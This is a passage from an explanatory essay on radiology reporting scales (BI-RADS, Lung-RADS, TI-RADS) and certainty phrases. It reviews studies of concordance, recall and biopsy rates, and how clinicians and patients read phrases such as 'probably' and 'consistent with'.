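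Concordance can also rise without any change in the advice women get. Suppose that 100 women were in category 3 in 1996 and that 51 of them were advised to have short-interval follow-up, the advice that matches the category. Radiologists then learn to use category 0 for women who need more images, and they move 33 of the other 49 women there without changing anyone's advice. Category 3 now has 67 women, 51 of whom have the matching advice, so concordance has risen from 51% to 76%, the same rise as in the registries. The category has become a better guide to the advice, which is useful to the next doctor.

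Breast MRI offers a rough comparison because the federal mammography rules do not cover it, according to the American College of Radiology's *Frequently Asked Questions* on MRI. The ACR only recommends the categories for MRI. Yee's *Are radiologists vexed by some BI-RADS breast MRI categories?* describes a study by the radiologist Amie Lee and colleagues of 8,283 MRI examinations from 2005 to 2011. Concordance between the category and the recommended action was 77% overall, 93% for category 2 and 74% for category 4, but only 36% for category 3.

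The 36% may not show what mammography would have looked like without the rule. BI-RADS has covered MRI only since 2003, and Lee's team pointed out that there were few data on which MRI findings belong in category 3, so radiologists may have been unsure what they were looking at. The MRI figures still show that publishing a table of categories and actions isn't enough to make radiologists follow it.

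Concordance was also low, at 56%, for category 6, which is for cancers already confirmed by biopsy. A common mismatch was a recommendation for biopsy, and in these cases the category was often more likely to be wrong than the advice. If a woman with a known cancer has a second suspicious finding, the radiologist should assign category 4 or 5 to the examination. Lee's team warned that a category 6 label could lead surgeons to miss the additional cancer. When the category and the advice don't match, an auditor has to look at the case to find out which is wrong.

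In mammography, recommendations for the same category still varied after 2001. Erin Aiello Bowles and colleagues linked consortium data from 2001 to 2006 with information on 196 radiologists. According to Health Imaging's report on the *AJR* study, they found that the chance that a "probably benign" assessment led to a recommendation for short-interval follow-up depended on characteristics of both the patient and the radiologist.

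### Why the fifth edition loosened the link

Some mismatches between the category and the recommended action are deliberate, and older versions of BI-RADS had no good way to record them. For example, a woman may have a small group of round calcifications that belongs in category 3. But she is very anxious, or her doctor has some other reason for concern, and everyone agrees on a biopsy instead of follow-up.

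Before the fifth edition of BI-RADS, a radiologist had to consider raising a category 3 lesion to category 4 to get a biopsy, as the radiologist Ulrich Bick described at a European congress (AuntMinnie, *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management*, 2014). The fifth edition removed the need for this. The preface to the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas* uses nearly the same example and allows the radiologist to report category 3 without recommending follow-up. It adds that the usual management will still be appropriate for the most part.

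Raising a lesion's category to match a biopsy the patient wants distorts the stated probability. Suppose a clinic has 100 lesions in category 4A, of which 6 are cancer, and another 100 probably benign lesions, of which 1 is cancer, in patients who insist on a biopsy. If radiologists must move the second group to 4A, that category has 7 cancers among 200 lesions, and its cancer rate drops from 6% to 3.5%. This is still inside the range for 4A (above 2%, up to 10%), so checking the observed rate against the range wouldn't reveal the problem. The 100 women in the second group would have reports that put their risk above 2% when it is about 1%.

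A forced link could do more harm in the other direction. A clinic might have 500 lesions in category 3, of which 5 are cancer, and 20 frail patients whose suspicious lesions carry a 30% risk of cancer but who are too ill for a biopsy. If radiologists call those lesions "probably benign" so that they can recommend monitoring, category 3 will contain 11 cancers among 520 lesions. Its cancer rate rises from 1% to 2.1%, just over its ceiling, and 20 people with a substantial risk of cancer receive reassuring reports. The fifth edition handles such cases by suggesting that the report recommend biopsy "in the absence of clinical contraindication", which lets the patient and her doctor postpone it while the lesion stays in category 4.

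In 1997, a family doctor who saw only the words "probably benign" on a screening report and assumed that the radiologist wanted short-interval follow-up would have been wrong about 60% of the time. The category was meant to convey the recommended action as well as the assessment, but the doctor had to read the recommendation separately to know what the radiologist advised.

Audits are also harder when the recommendation does not always follow the category, as Geller and colleagues warned in 2002. The fifth edition counts a category 3 assessment after a full diagnostic workup as a negative result, on the grounds that the radiologist has not recommended a biopsy. That reasoning fails for the anxious woman with calcifications, who has a category 3 assessment and a biopsy recommendation. An auditor who sees only the category cannot distinguish her case from an ordinary one. Seeing the recommendation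 as well would reveal the mismatch, but the auditor still could not tell whether it was a deliberate exception or a mistake unless the radiologist had written down the reason.

The best arrangement is probably a default action for each category, with freedom to depart from it for a recorded reason. Separating the action from the category also changes how to interpret a concordance score. Before 2013, every mismatch was in some sense an error, but now a practice with 100% concordance may have radiologists who never adapt their advice to the patient, or who still adjust the category to fit the advice.

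AI software could match the recommended action to the category 100% of the time simply by looking up each action in a table. This would create pressure to change the category instead, as in Bick's account. A doctor who disagrees with the automatic recommendation will override the category if that is the only way to change the recommendation. Anyone who later uses the overridden categories to check or retrain the system would mistake a patient's preference for a fact about the image.

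### What the current version does

Reviews of the v2025 manual differ on whether it keeps the link between category and recommended action. Kaplan and Aydemir list an "uncoupled" principle among its changes and say that the same category can lead to different recommendations in different clinical contexts. Minichetti and colleagues write that v2025 preserves the link between imaging findings and management recommendations.

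The two descriptions can be reconciled, because v2025 still pairs each category with a default step and still lets a radiologist depart from it. Kaplan and Aydemir's account makes the separation seem newer than it is, since the 2013 preface already allowed it. The ACR's list of the main changes in v2025 includes no new rule on the subject. Assessment and management recommendations remain separate items in the report, as they were in 2013.

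The American College of Radiology's guidance includes several cases in which the same category properly comes with different advice. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) on mammography say that a man with a normal mammogram needs a category like anyone else, but that annual screening is not usually appropriate for him. They also say that if a radiologist wants an MRI after a woman's diagnostic mammogram and ultrasound, the radiologist should give a final category based on the images so far and put the MRI in the recommendations, and that the report still stands if she never has the MRI.

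If a woman's MRI looks benign but her mammogram is suspicious, the guidance on MRI lets the radiologist report the MRI as category 2 and, in a separate sentence, recommend a biopsy because of the mammogram. The recommendation can differ from the category because it has to take account of everything known about the patient, and the category describes only one examination. The ACR's *Citation and Usage Guidelines* describes BI-RADS as "not meant to dictate individual case management decisions".

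### Whether doctors and patients follow the advice

Losses at each step compound. If reports recommended short-interval follow-up for 75% of women in category 3, and 70% of those women came back, only about 53% of women in category 3 would have the follow-up the category calls for.

The recommended action depends first on the referring doctor, and one old survey suggests that many doctors knew little about BI-RADS. AuntMinnie's *Unneeded breast surgeon referrals caused by clinician ignorance of BI-RADS terms* describes the results, which were presented at the centennial meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society. Of the 75 clinicians in the analysis, mostly internists and gynaecologists, 47% were unaware of a requirement on radiologists. According to the headline, ignorance of the terms led to unneeded referrals to surgeons. Only 15% of the clinicians who received the survey returned it,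 so the 47% figure is weak evidence about doctors at the time and even weaker evidence about doctors now.

How often patients complete follow-up varies widely with who they are and where they go for care. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Looks at Contributing Factors to Incomplete Follow-Up for BI-RADS 3 Findings* reports that 29% of patients whose first examination was an MRI had no follow-up imaging after a category 3 result. The figure was 30% for women in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods and 45% for Asian women. When a breast oncology or breast surgery department had ordered the follow-up, only 35% of patients completed it. Some of those patients may have had a biopsy or an operation instead, and a count of follow-up images would not include that care.

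Follow-up was much better at the specialist centre in *A Retrospective Analysis of Diagnostic Breast Imaging Outcomes in Young Women*. Of 41 patients in category 3, 38 (93%) had the recommended imaging, and the records had no information about the other three. None of the 41 moved up to category 4 or 5 at that follow-up.

In the same study, all 30 patients in categories 4 and 5 had a recommendation for biopsy, and 25 (83%) had one, after a median of 3.7 weeks. With only 30 patients, the true rate at similar centres could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Ten of the 25 had cancer. Five young women did not have a biopsy despite the plain recommendation, and a clear category and action can't remove obstacles such as cost, fear or a missed telephone call.

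Patients can also depart from the advice by having more done than it recommends. In Zaria, Nigeria, *Breast Imaging Reporting and Data Systems category 3 (probably benign) breast lesions* found that only four patients kept to the recommended ultrasound schedule of 6, 12 and 24 months, and that the biopsy rate was high. The researchers thought that patients might have chosen biopsy for a quicker answer because they feared cancer, and that people in the community had little local evidence that such lesions are rarely cancer. A woman who doubts that her risk of cancer is "at most 2%" has little reason to accept two years of waiting.

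Adherence to Lung-RADS intervals is also hard to measure because two hospitals may put the same patient in different categories, as often happened in the South Korean study. The patient could then follow one hospital's schedule exactly and be far off the other's.

Missed follow-up matters most for category 3, because waiting is safe only if someone checks the finding again. AuntMinnie's *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* (2020) describes a study, led by Wendie Berg, of more than 40,000 women with "probably benign" findings after screening mammography. Fewer than 2% turned out to have cancer, and doctors had diagnosed more than half of those cancers by six months.

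Among 1,000 such women with a cancer rate at the 2% ceiling, twenty have cancer, and more than ten of them would learn of it by the six-month appointment. If 30% of the women skipped that appointment, and their risk was the same as everyone else's, at least three of those cancers would probably go undetected for longer. The ACR's choice of 2% as the threshold for recommending biopsy instead of waiting therefore depends partly on whether patients return. For a patient who is unlikely to return, a doctor might reasonably recommend a biopsy at a lower risk, and the report can still give her true category.

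## What categories did to recall rates and biopsies

When a hospital adopts a scale such as BI-RADS, its radiologists start using the same words and the same threshold for acting rather than waiting. Either change could alter how many people the hospital recalls or sends for a biopsy.

If a clinic recalls everyone with a lung nodule of 4 mm or more and then raises the cut-off to 6 mm, it will recall fewer people, whatever words it uses in its reports. Shared wording could also have an effect, because a doctor who reads "probably benign" may be more willing to wait than one who reads a description with no conclusion. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to change the words and keep the cut-off the same.

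### Lung-RADS and the National Lung Screening Trial

In Lung-RADS, the scale for lung cancer screening, categories 1 and 2 are negative, and the person comes back for the next annual CT scan. Categories 3 and 4 are positive and lead to more imaging or other tests before then. The ACR released the scale in 2014, after the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) had shown that annual CT scans reduced deaths from lung cancer among heavy smokers. The trial's own definition of a positive scan had produced many false alarms.

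In *Performance of Lung-RADS in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2015), Pinsky, Gierada and colleagues applied the Lung-RADS criteria retrospectively to 26,455 first scans and 48,671 later ones. The false positive rate is the share of people without lung cancer whose scan was positive.

| Scans | Measure | Trial's own rule | Lung-RADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | False positive rate | 26.6% | 12.8% |
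| First | Sensitivity | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Later | False positive rate | 21.8% | 5.3% |
| Later | Sensitivity | 93.8% | 78.6% |

In the first round, 292 people had lung cancer. Lung-RADS would have spared about 3,600 people a false alarm in that round but missed 25 cancers that the trial's rule caught, or roughly 144 false alarms avoided for each extra cancer missed. The positive predictive value would have risen from 3.8% to 6.9%. Some of the missed cancers would have been found a year later, but a retrospective study can't show how the delay would have affected the patients.

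*Performance of Lung-RADS in different target populations* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) attributes the drop in false positives to the higher size threshold for a positive first scan. It describes the increase in missed cancers as slight, although the share missed in that round rose from 6.5% to 15.1%.

Lung-RADS also changed how nodules are measured. *Incidence Lung Cancer after a Negative CT Screening in the National Lung Screening Trial* reports that the trial counted a nodule as positive if its longest diameter was at least 4 mm. Lung-RADS uses the average of the long and short diameters, which must be at least 6 mm for a solid nodule on a first scan to count as positive. A solid nodule measuring 7 mm by 4 mm on a first scan would therefore be positive in the trial but negative under Lung-RADS, because its average diameter is 5.5 mm.

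*Projected outcomes using different nodule sizes to define a positive CT lung cancer screening examination* (Gierada, Pinsky and colleagues, 2014) used data from the same trial to estimate the effect of changing only the cut-off. The largest nodule was 7 mm or less in 64% of the positive scans. Raising the cut-off from 4 mm to 5 mm would have avoided 15.8% of the false positives and missed or delayed 1.0% of the cancer diagnoses. Raising it to 8 mm would have avoided 65.8% of the false positives and missed or delayed 10.5% of the diagnoses.

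The 8 mm result is very close to the Lung-RADS result. The rates that Pinsky and colleagues report imply that Lung-RADS produced about 66% fewer false positives than the trial's own rule over all three rounds. Lung-RADS also flagged fewer cancers than the trial's rule, 9% fewer in the first round and 16% fewer in later rounds. The comparison is rough, because one study counted missed or delayed diagnoses and the other measured sensitivity. Still, a size cut-off with no categories seems to have done about as well as Lung-RADS.

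Another screening cohort, the International Early Lung Cancer Action Program, shows the same trade-off. *Definition of a positive test result in computed tomography screening for lung cancer* reports results for several cut-offs on the cohort's first scans.

| Cut-off | Positive scans | Reduction in work-up | Cancer diagnoses delayed (by up to nine months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 10.2% | 36% | 0% |
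| 7 mm | 7.1% | 56% | 5.0% |
| 8 mm | 5.1% | 68% | 5.9% |
| 9 mm | 4.0% | 75% | 6.7% |

*Screening for lung cancer* (2014) repeated the exercise with NLST data and found that higher cut-offs would have delayed 0.9% to 9.9% of the 232 cancer diagnoses made in the first year.

The ACR has also changed the criteria for its categories while keeping the labels. In 2019, version 1.1 of Lung-RADS put nodules under 10 mm beside a fissure between lobes of the lung into category 2, because they are typically benign. According to Mao and colleagues, the revision reduced false positives further in a subset of the trial's participants. In their own meta-analysis, however, pooled specificity was lower for version 1.1 (81%) than for version 1.0 (90%). But only four studies tested the newer version, and one included only people who had nodules, so the two figures describe different populations.

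Lung-RADS probably reduces invasive procedures less than it reduces false positives. *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening* (Ledda, Funk and Sverzellati, 2024) cites an estimate from NLST data that Lung-RADS could prevent about one in four of the invasive procedures that follow false positives. That is a much smaller reduction than the halving of false positives on first scans. The false positives that Lung-RADS removes come mostly from small nodules, and doctors would presumably have checked most of those with another scan rather than a biopsy.

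An AI developer could produce similar changes by raising the score at which software flags a scan. If the developer introduced named categories in the same update, users might credit the names for the drop in false alarms.

### Lung-RADS in ordinary practice

*Lung cancer screening in Appalachian Kentucky* (Cardarelli, Madabhushi and colleagues, 2019) covers 774 people who had a first screening scan at a rural hospital between 2015 and 2018. The hospital's radiologists used Lung-RADS from the start. Further testing was done on 84 people (10.9%), compared with a figure of 24.2% for the NLST. Cardarelli and colleagues concluded that Lung-RADS had significantly reduced unnecessary testing.

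The two percentages measure different things. *Early Detection of Lung Cancer* reports 24.2% as the trial's rate of positive results, which is almost the same as its 18,141 positive scans divided by the roughly 75,000 scans in all three rounds. The closest Kentucky equivalent is the 14.7% of people in category 3 or higher. Applying Lung-RADS to the trial's first scans gives 13.7%, so the hospital's radiologists called scans positive about as often as the retrospective study would predict.

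About 114 people in Kentucky had a positive result, but only 84 had further tests, so at least 30 had none on record. Some may not have been due for the test yet, and others may never have come back. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* cites a US study in which only 42.6% of people with positive scans had the recommended follow-up, with adherence rising from 30% in category 3 to 68% in the highest categories. Missed appointments also reduce testing, and if we only count tests, that reduction looks like a benefit of the scale.

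Doctors also diagnosed cancer in a larger share of the Kentucky patients (2.3%, compared with 1.1% in the trial), so a higher proportion of those tested would have had cancer under almost any rule. And the study had no group whose radiologists worked without Lung-RADS.

Elsewhere, results under Lung-RADS vary a good deal. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that 11.4% to 19.6% of scans are positive in practice, and Ledda and colleagues cite three studies with false positive rates between 10% and 25%.

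A new category can also change the recall rate by changing what counts as positive. NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial, measured the volume of nodules and had an "indeterminate" result between negative and positive, so that "positive" was reserved for people who needed a full workup. In the NLST, a 5 mm nodule and an obvious tumour both counted as positive. *Recommendations for Implementing Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose Computed Tomography in Europe* reports that only 2.6% of first results in NELSON were positive, with a positive predictive value of 36%, compared with 27% and 3.8% in the NLST. But people with an indeterminate nodule needed another scan to check for growth, so more than 2.6% had extra imaging.

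### The Dutch breast screening programme

The Dutch breast screening programme adopted the BI-RADS vocabulary but not all of its recommended actions. The programme invites women for a mammogram every two years and refers those with suspicious results to a hospital. Its training centre had seen miscommunication between screening radiologists, family doctors and hospital specialists during site visits, and BI-RADS was supposed to help them communicate better. A pilot began in the Amsterdam region, and the national health institute made the categories compulsory in 2008.

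Category 3 did not suit the Dutch screening programme, which could not offer short-interval follow-up. Timmers, van Doorne-Nagtegaal and colleagues (2012), in *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) in the Dutch breast cancer screening*, reviewed the findings that radiologists had put in categories 0 and 3 during the pilot. Both groups were a mix of mildly suspicious abnormalities that needed more imaging, so the team merged them under category 0, and the national version left out category 3. Category 0, which is not assigned a likelihood of cancer in the US, came to mean low suspicion in the Netherlands.

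The pilot covered 93,793 women screened in 2005 and 2006. Radiologists referred 1,559 of them, or 1.7%. The table counts referred breasts rather than referred women because a few women had findings in both.

| Category | Referrals | Cancers | PPV | Had a biopsy or other invasive procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 811 | 114 | 14.1% | 47% |
| 4 | 578 | 226 | 39.1% | 63% |
| 5 | 156 | 145 | 92.9% | 96% |

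The categories clearly gave the hospitals some information about risk, but there were too many cancers in category 0 to ignore. Sending the women in that category back to routine screening would have cut referrals by more than half, but the programme would have missed 114 of the 485 cancers it found. Of those 114, 38% were smaller than 1 cm.

The pilot's four screening units used the labels very differently. One put 27% of its referrals in category 0 and 62% in category 4, while another put 72% in category 0 and 20% in category 4. Category 4 findings were cancer 30% of the time in the first unit and 60% in the second. Across all referrals, however, 32% were cancer in the first unit and 30% in the second, and sensitivity was 68% and 66%. The differences in labelling had little effect on how well the units chose which women to refer. Categories 0, 4 and 5 all led to the hospital, so the choice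 among them could not affect whether a woman was recalled.

Timmers and colleagues give no referral rate for Amsterdam before the pilot, so their study can't show whether BI-RADS changed recall. The national recall rate rose over the years, and *The dilemma of recalling well-circumscribed masses in a screening population* (Geertse, van der Waal and colleagues, 2023) puts it at 23.9 per 1,000 women by 2019. But the programme also switched to digital mammography in 2009 and 2010, soon after the categories became compulsory. Rules for settling disagreements changed as well. In one southern region, a woman whose two readers disagreed was at first recalled automatically, but from 2015 a third radiologist was involved (Gommers, Voogd and colleagues, 2021, *Breast magnetic resonance imaging as a problem solving tool*). A before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the categories with the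 effects of these other changes.

In 2019, Dutch radiologists recalled 12.6 of every 1,000 women screened under category 0. These women made up 52.7% of all recalls, and 10% of them had cancer. Of those without cancer, 15% had a biopsy, compared with about 39% in the Amsterdam pilot, assuming that every woman with cancer in the pilot had an invasive procedure. The pilot covered only one region, but hospitals had apparently become much better at clearing these women with imaging alone, while the category's name stayed the same.

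The missing follow-up option matters most for smooth, well-defined masses. Geertse and colleagues studied 2,133 recalls for such masses between 2014 and 2019. At a woman's first screening, when there were no earlier images for comparison, 2.0% were cancer. At later screenings, when radiologists could see that a mass was new or growing, 10.6% were. The 2.0% rate is the maximum for the American "probably benign" category. A US radiologist would also recall a woman with such a mass at first screening for more images, but could then recommend repeat imaging in six months. Dutch screening radiologists must choose between sending her to hospital now and waiting two years. Geertse and colleagues suggest that waiting may be reasonable at first screening because these cancers generally have a good prognosis.

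When one screening programme borrows another's categories, the same category can also carry a different cancer risk because the programmes recall different women. Timmers and colleagues found PPVs of 39% for category 4 and 93% for category 5 in Dutch screening, which they compare with US figures of 16.7% and 68.4%. Dutch radiologists recall unusually few women, so those they recall are more likely to have cancer. An AI model trained on reports from both countries would have to learn a separate cancer risk for each category in each country.

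The San Francisco study of 1998 did compare BI-RADS with an older reporting system, but the lower sensitivity and higher positive predictive value it found under BI-RADS could again reflect a change in the threshold for calling a mammogram positive.

### Thyroid biopsies under TI-RADS

Thyroid nodules are very common and mostly harmless, so doctors want to avoid needless biopsies. ACR TI-RADS gives a nodule points for five ultrasound features and converts the total into a category from TR1 (benign) to TR5 (highly suspicious). It recommends a biopsy based on both category and size: from 10 mm for TR5, 15 mm for TR4 and 25 mm for TR3, with no biopsy for TR1 or TR2. The ACR could therefore change the number of biopsies by adjusting the size thresholds, without renaming or redefining the categories.

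*Comparison of Thyroid Risk Categorization Systems and Fine-Needle Aspiration Recommendations* (Hoang, Middleton and colleagues, 2021) applied five sets of criteria to the same 27,933 nodules.

| Criteria | Nodules that would need a biopsy |
|---|---|
| AI-TIRADS | 26.3% |
| ACR TI-RADS | 29.1% |
| EU-TIRADS (European) | 38.9% |
| K-TIRADS (Korean) | 57.0% |
| American Thyroid Association | 58.7% |

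All five sort nodules into named levels of suspicion, but the highest biopsy rate is more than twice the lowest. Hoang and colleagues put the ACR's lower rate down to differences in size thresholds and in the criteria for each level. The five largely agree on the most suspicious nodules, where the biopsy rate ranges from 68.7% to 75.5%. (Middleton and another co-author, Franklin Tessler, also wrote the ACR's white paper on TI-RADS.)

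Several studies have applied TI-RADS to nodules that doctors had already biopsied and projected that it would have avoided many of those biopsies. In *Reducing the Number of Unnecessary Thyroid Biopsies While Improving Diagnostic Accuracy*, the various scales would have avoided between 17.1% and 53.4% of 502 biopsies, with the ACR's version avoiding the most. This method can only show a reduction in biopsies, because it leaves out every nodule that a doctor had decided to watch but that would have qualified for a biopsy under the scale.

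Hospitals that adopted TI-RADS have had mixed results. *Correlation of ACR TI-RADS and Patient Outcomes in a Real-World Cohort* (Wilkinson, Cawood and colleagues, 2023) compared two 18-month periods in Canterbury, New Zealand, one before and one after radiologists began to report the categories. The share of patients who had a needle biopsy fell from 60% to 49%, and the share who had surgery fell from 18% to 14%. Cancer diagnoses did not change significantly.

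If doctors had followed the size criteria strictly in the second period, 58% of patients would have had a biopsy, about the same as before, so the criteria can't explain the fall in biopsies. Of the 501 nodules that met the criteria, 185 had no biopsy or surgical result. Perhaps a label such as "mildly suspicious" reassured doctors and patients enough to wait on a biopsy even when a nodule met the criteria for one. This would be an effect of the wording, and it is the best hint of one in these studies.

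This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had no comparison group and other things changed between the two periods. For instance, doctors may have become more worried about overdiagnosis, and the second period began in January 2020, shortly before COVID-19 disrupted hospital care. Wilkinson and colleagues note that biopsies increased at other New Zealand centres after they introduced TI-RADS.

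The wording of the categories may have reassured people, but it was not very accurate. Among nodules with a definite diagnosis, cancer rates were 3% in TR3, 5% in TR4 and 12% in TR5, the category called "highly suspicious". The rate for all nodules was 5%, so knowing that a nodule was in TR3 or TR4, as 63% were, added little information about its risk.

Zhao and colleagues compared 13,156 patients at another hospital across two periods, 2014–2017 and 2019–2022. Thyroid ultrasounds fell from 10,811 to 9,112, and more patients had only one, but the numbers of biopsies and operations stayed about the same. In a sample of 635 patients, care followed the TI-RADS recommendation in 70% of cases.

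A hospital in Ontario biopsied 57 nodules in the year before it adopted TI-RADS and 57 in the thirteen months after. Abou Shaar, Meteb and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Number of Unnecessary Thyroid Nodule Biopsies*, still conclude that the scale significantly reduces unnecessary biopsies, based on a projection that 30 of the first 57 nodules could have gone without a biopsy. Doctors may have become better at choosing which nodules to biopsy, since the number of samples with at least an uncertain or suspicious result rose from 8 to 21. But the hospital already used named levels of suspicion, with different size limits, before it adopted TI-RADS, so the study compares one set of categories with another.

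None of these lung, breast and thyroid studies isolates the effect of the vocabulary. In *Reduction in Thyroid Nodule Biopsies and Improved Accuracy* (Hoang, Middleton and colleagues, 2018), eight radiologists reviewed 100 nodules, recorded their features and gave their own advice on biopsy. The researchers then applied the TI-RADS criteria to those features. This removes differences between patients, but the radiologists never worked with the categories, so the study tests the criteria rather than the vocabulary. *Impact of Reporting ACR TI-RADS Scores on Concordance of Thyroid Biopsy Requests* compared 91 patients whose ultrasound reports had a TI-RADS score with 407 whose reports did not. All 498 had already been referred for a biopsy, so the study can test whether a score makes requests fit the guidelines better, but it excludes patients whose doctors saw a reassuring score and never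 requested a biopsy.

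## How clinicians and patients read certainty phrases

Many radiology reports don't use categories with a stated risk. A CT report might say only that a liver lesion is "suspicious for metastasis", and the doctor who ordered the scan has to work out how likely the radiologist thinks that is. If the radiologist meant 75% and the doctor takes it to mean 40%, the patient may wait for another scan instead of having a biopsy, even though the radiologist read the image correctly.

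A certainty lexicon gives each phrase a stated probability so that readers understand it as the writer intended. Some studies of these lexicons measure whether people like them, and others test whether readers do understand the phrases as intended. Only a few test whether readers then make different decisions. A doctor may approve of a lexicon without ever looking at its definitions, or may understand "about 75%" and still order the same test as before.

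### How far doctors agree on the phrases

In an early survey, Khorasani and colleagues (2003) asked radiologists and referring doctors to rank 15 common phrases from most to least certain. Agreement was poor, according to *Communication in radiology* (da Silva, Mendes and colleagues, 2022). The radiologists agreed most on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely".

*Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* measured how often radiologists use certainty phrases that they and referring doctors understand in much the same way. It covered 5,598 abdominal imaging reports from one academic hospital over three months of 2016. Of these, 2,071 contained at least one of 16 certainty phrases, but only 119 of the 2,071 (6%) contained one of the three that both groups understood similarly ("diagnostic of", "represents" and "unlikely"). Radiologists mostly wrote "likely" or "may represent".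 They couldn't simply switch to the three clear phrases, because none of them suits a lesion with an even chance of being cancer.

Radiologists also choose different words for the same degree of certainty. In *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019), 142 radiologists at one hospital picked a phrase for each of six levels of certainty. The most common choice for a high likelihood was "most likely", but only 31% chose it. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means complete agreement, was 0.217.

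Radiologists can agree more easily on what a phrase means than on which phrase to use, since one who would write "probably" may still understand "most likely". In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues asked 54 radiologists to place 26 phrases on a five-point scale, from under 10% to over 90%. The answers were fairly consistent, with standard deviations of at most 0.74 of a point. Agreement was closer than in Khorasani's study, but this must be partly due to the format, because five options leave less room for disagreement than a ranking of 15 phrases.

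Da Silva's team surveyed 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a cancer centre in São Paulo, who placed ten terms on a scale from 1 to 10. Agreement was low (kappa between 0.10 and 0.35), although the two groups had similar averages for most terms. The referring doctors rated "possible" higher on average (7.8) than "suspicious" (7.4), while the radiologists rated "possible" lower (6.9) than "suspicious" (8.2). If a radiologist changed "possible" to "suspicious" because a lesion looked worse, the average referring doctor would have thought the radiologist was slightly less worried than before.

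Two US surveys of emergency departments are more reassuring. *Are We Speaking the Same Language?* (Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 32 radiologists and 42 emergency doctors at one institution about 18 phrases and found a significant difference between the groups only on "compatible with". *Multicenter survey clarifying phrases in emergency radiology reports* (2022), which covered seven academic centres, also found only minor differences between the two groups' averages for most phrases, but answers varied widely within each group.

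Radiologists and emergency doctors can give a phrase the same average meaning even when individual doctors misunderstand each other. Suppose half of radiologists use "likely" to mean 60% and the other half use it to mean 90%, and emergency doctors are split in the same way. Both groups average 75%, so a survey comparing averages would find no difference between them. Yet half the time, the emergency doctor would read "likely" as 30 percentage points higher or lower than the radiologist meant.

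### How patients read the same phrases

Many patients can now read their own reports online. *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey by the radiologist Marina Mityul and colleagues in St. Louis. They asked 59 radiologists and 115 patients waiting for scans how likely cancer was when a report used each of ten phrases. Respondents chose from five bands: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–99% and 100%.

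| Phrase used with "metastatic disease" | Median patient's answer | Median radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic for | 76–99% | 100% |
| Probably | 100% | 76–99% |
| Consistent with | 51–75% | 76–99% |
| Suspicious for | 26–50% | 51–75% |
| May represent | 51–75% | 26–50% |
| Cannot be excluded | 26–50% | 26–50% |

Radiologists and patients differed significantly on eight of the ten phrases. The difference for "may represent" was not significant, although the medians differed. The median patient took "probably" to mean certainty and "diagnostic for" to mean something less, while radiologists read them the other way round.

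Patients may have been reading some of the phrases in their ordinary sense. In everyday English, evidence that is "consistent with" an explanation just doesn't contradict it, but in a radiology report the phrase usually means that the radiologist is nearly sure. A patient is unlikely to realize that the phrase is a technical term, because the words are familiar.

### The Sloan Kettering lexicon

Radiologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center developed a five-level certainty lexicon in 2009. *How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak, 2016) says that the hospital includes it in every radiology report. The table compares its definitions with the scores that radiologists at a different hospital gave the same or similar words in Lakhani's study. On that scale, 5 meant over 90%, 4 about 75%, 3 about 50%, 2 about 25% and 1 under 10%.

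| Phrase | Sloan Kettering definition | Average score in Lakhani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with | Over 90% | 4.60 |
| Suspicious for, or probable | About 75% | 3.84 ("suspicious"), 3.70 ("probably") |
| Possible | About 50% | 2.77 ("possibly") |
| Less likely | About 25% | Not tested |
| Unlikely | Under 10% | 1.84 |

Most of the definitions are close to how radiologists already use the words, which should make them easier to learn. The exception is "unlikely". An average of 1.84 with a standard deviation of 0.37 implies that about 84% of the radiologists put it at about 25%, and about 16% put it under 10%. If a report calls a 5% risk "unlikely", a doctor who hasn't read the definitions could therefore think the risk is several times higher.

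The lexicon also leaves gaps between its levels. A Sloan Kettering radiologist who is 85% sure must choose between "about 75%" and "over 90%", and two radiologists with the same opinion could reasonably choose differently. BI-RADS sets boundaries between its categories, so a 30% risk of cancer clearly belongs in category 4B.

Wibmer, Vargas and colleagues (2014) studied how the lexicon affected prostate MRI reports. They compared radiologists' descriptions of the chance that a tumour had spread through the capsule around the prostate with what pathologists found after surgery. In their conference poster, they counted 49 different expressions of certainty in 396 reports from 2007. The journal version, *Value of a standardized lexicon for reporting levels of diagnostic certainty*, reports 38 expressions for 254 patients from before the lexicon was introduced. After it was introduced, radiologists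 used one of its five phrases in 85% of cases. In the other 15%, they described how the tumour lay against the capsule without choosing a phrase.

The more certain the phrase, the more often pathologists found that the tumour had spread through the capsule. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.852, so if we pick at random one patient whose tumour had spread this way and one whose tumour had not, the first has about an 85% chance of having the more certain phrase, counting ties as half.

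This AUC comes only from reports written with the lexicon, so it can't show that the lexicon improved accuracy. Wibmer and colleagues describe it as similar to earlier figures for MRI. The AUC also doesn't show whether the stated percentages were right, because it depends only on how well the phrases rank patients. If the hospital had defined "possible" as 20% instead of 50%, but radiologists had used it for the same patients, the AUC would have been the same. Only an audit of each phrase could test the definitions. The AUC also doesn't measure whether surgeons understood the new reports better than the old ones.

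### Getting radiologists to use a scale

Sloan Kettering phased in its lexicon over five years, and da Silva and colleagues write that experienced radiologists were slower to accept it. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, teaches its radiologists to use a similar scale in a course called *Diagnostic Certainty Scale* (Shinagare, 2021). Its abdominal radiologists could choose to add the scale to the end of a report. One month after the scale was introduced, they had added it to 82 of the 2,310 reports that contained certainty phrases (3.6%). After two years, the monthly figure had risen to 1,862 of 4,644 (40.1%), though use varied very widely between radiologists. A hospital could raise the figure to 100% by putting the scale in its report template, but that wouldn't make radiologists choose their phrases more carefully.

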